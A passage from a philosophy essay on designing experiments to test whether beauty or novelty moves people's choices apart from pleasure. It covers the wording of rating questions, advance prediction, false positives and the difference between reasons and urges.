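The wording of the rating question can determine the result. *Aesthetic Emotions and Aesthetic People* reports research that measured pleasure and interest separately, instead of asking how much people liked works of art. If participants rate how much they "liked" a film, their ratings may include admiration for its beauty. Researchers using these ratings would then pair the beautiful film with a plain one that was more pleasant, and people who valued beauty for its own sake might split evenly between them. A theorist who follows Heathwood and defines pleasure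 by what people want during an experience should ask participants about those wants instead, and say so in advance.

She can revise her measure after a bad result, as long as she tests the new one on new choices. For example, if she thinks the participants overlooked a feeling of calm, she can add a question about how pleasant the calm felt, use the revised measure to match new pairs of films, and predict that choices within each pair will split evenly.

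Sripada answers the same complaint about a common value signal by tying the signal to specific claims about how people learn and choose. Someone who defends a single utility scale needs equally specific claims about pleasantness.

Pluralists can protect their view from refutation too, by proposing a new feature after each failure. If researchers test twenty features that have no effect, each at the 5 per cent level, they will get one false positive on average. Before the experiment, a pluralist should therefore name the feature and say which option it will favour.

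### Reasons and pushes

Even a perfect experiment of this kind could show only that beauty moves people to choose the film, not that it gives them a reason to. Someone who keeps picking at a scab feels a strong urge to do it but may see no reason to. Beauty might push viewers towards a film in the same way.

Later endorsement is a partial test. A viewer who would choose the film again after thinking it over is unlike the person with the scab, who wishes she had stopped. But people can endorse a choice by mistake. If, as Kauppinen thinks, people who value novelty for its own sake are confusing it with pleasure, they will still sincerely endorse their choices.

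Researchers could test for this mistake by telling participants that the two films would be equally pleasant, that neither would teach them anything useful, and that they would soon forget both. If participants believed this and still wanted the beautiful film, confusion about pleasure would be a less likely explanation. A one-scale theorist about reasons could still say that their preference had no basis, but she would have to argue for that, because more data about their choices couldn't settle it.
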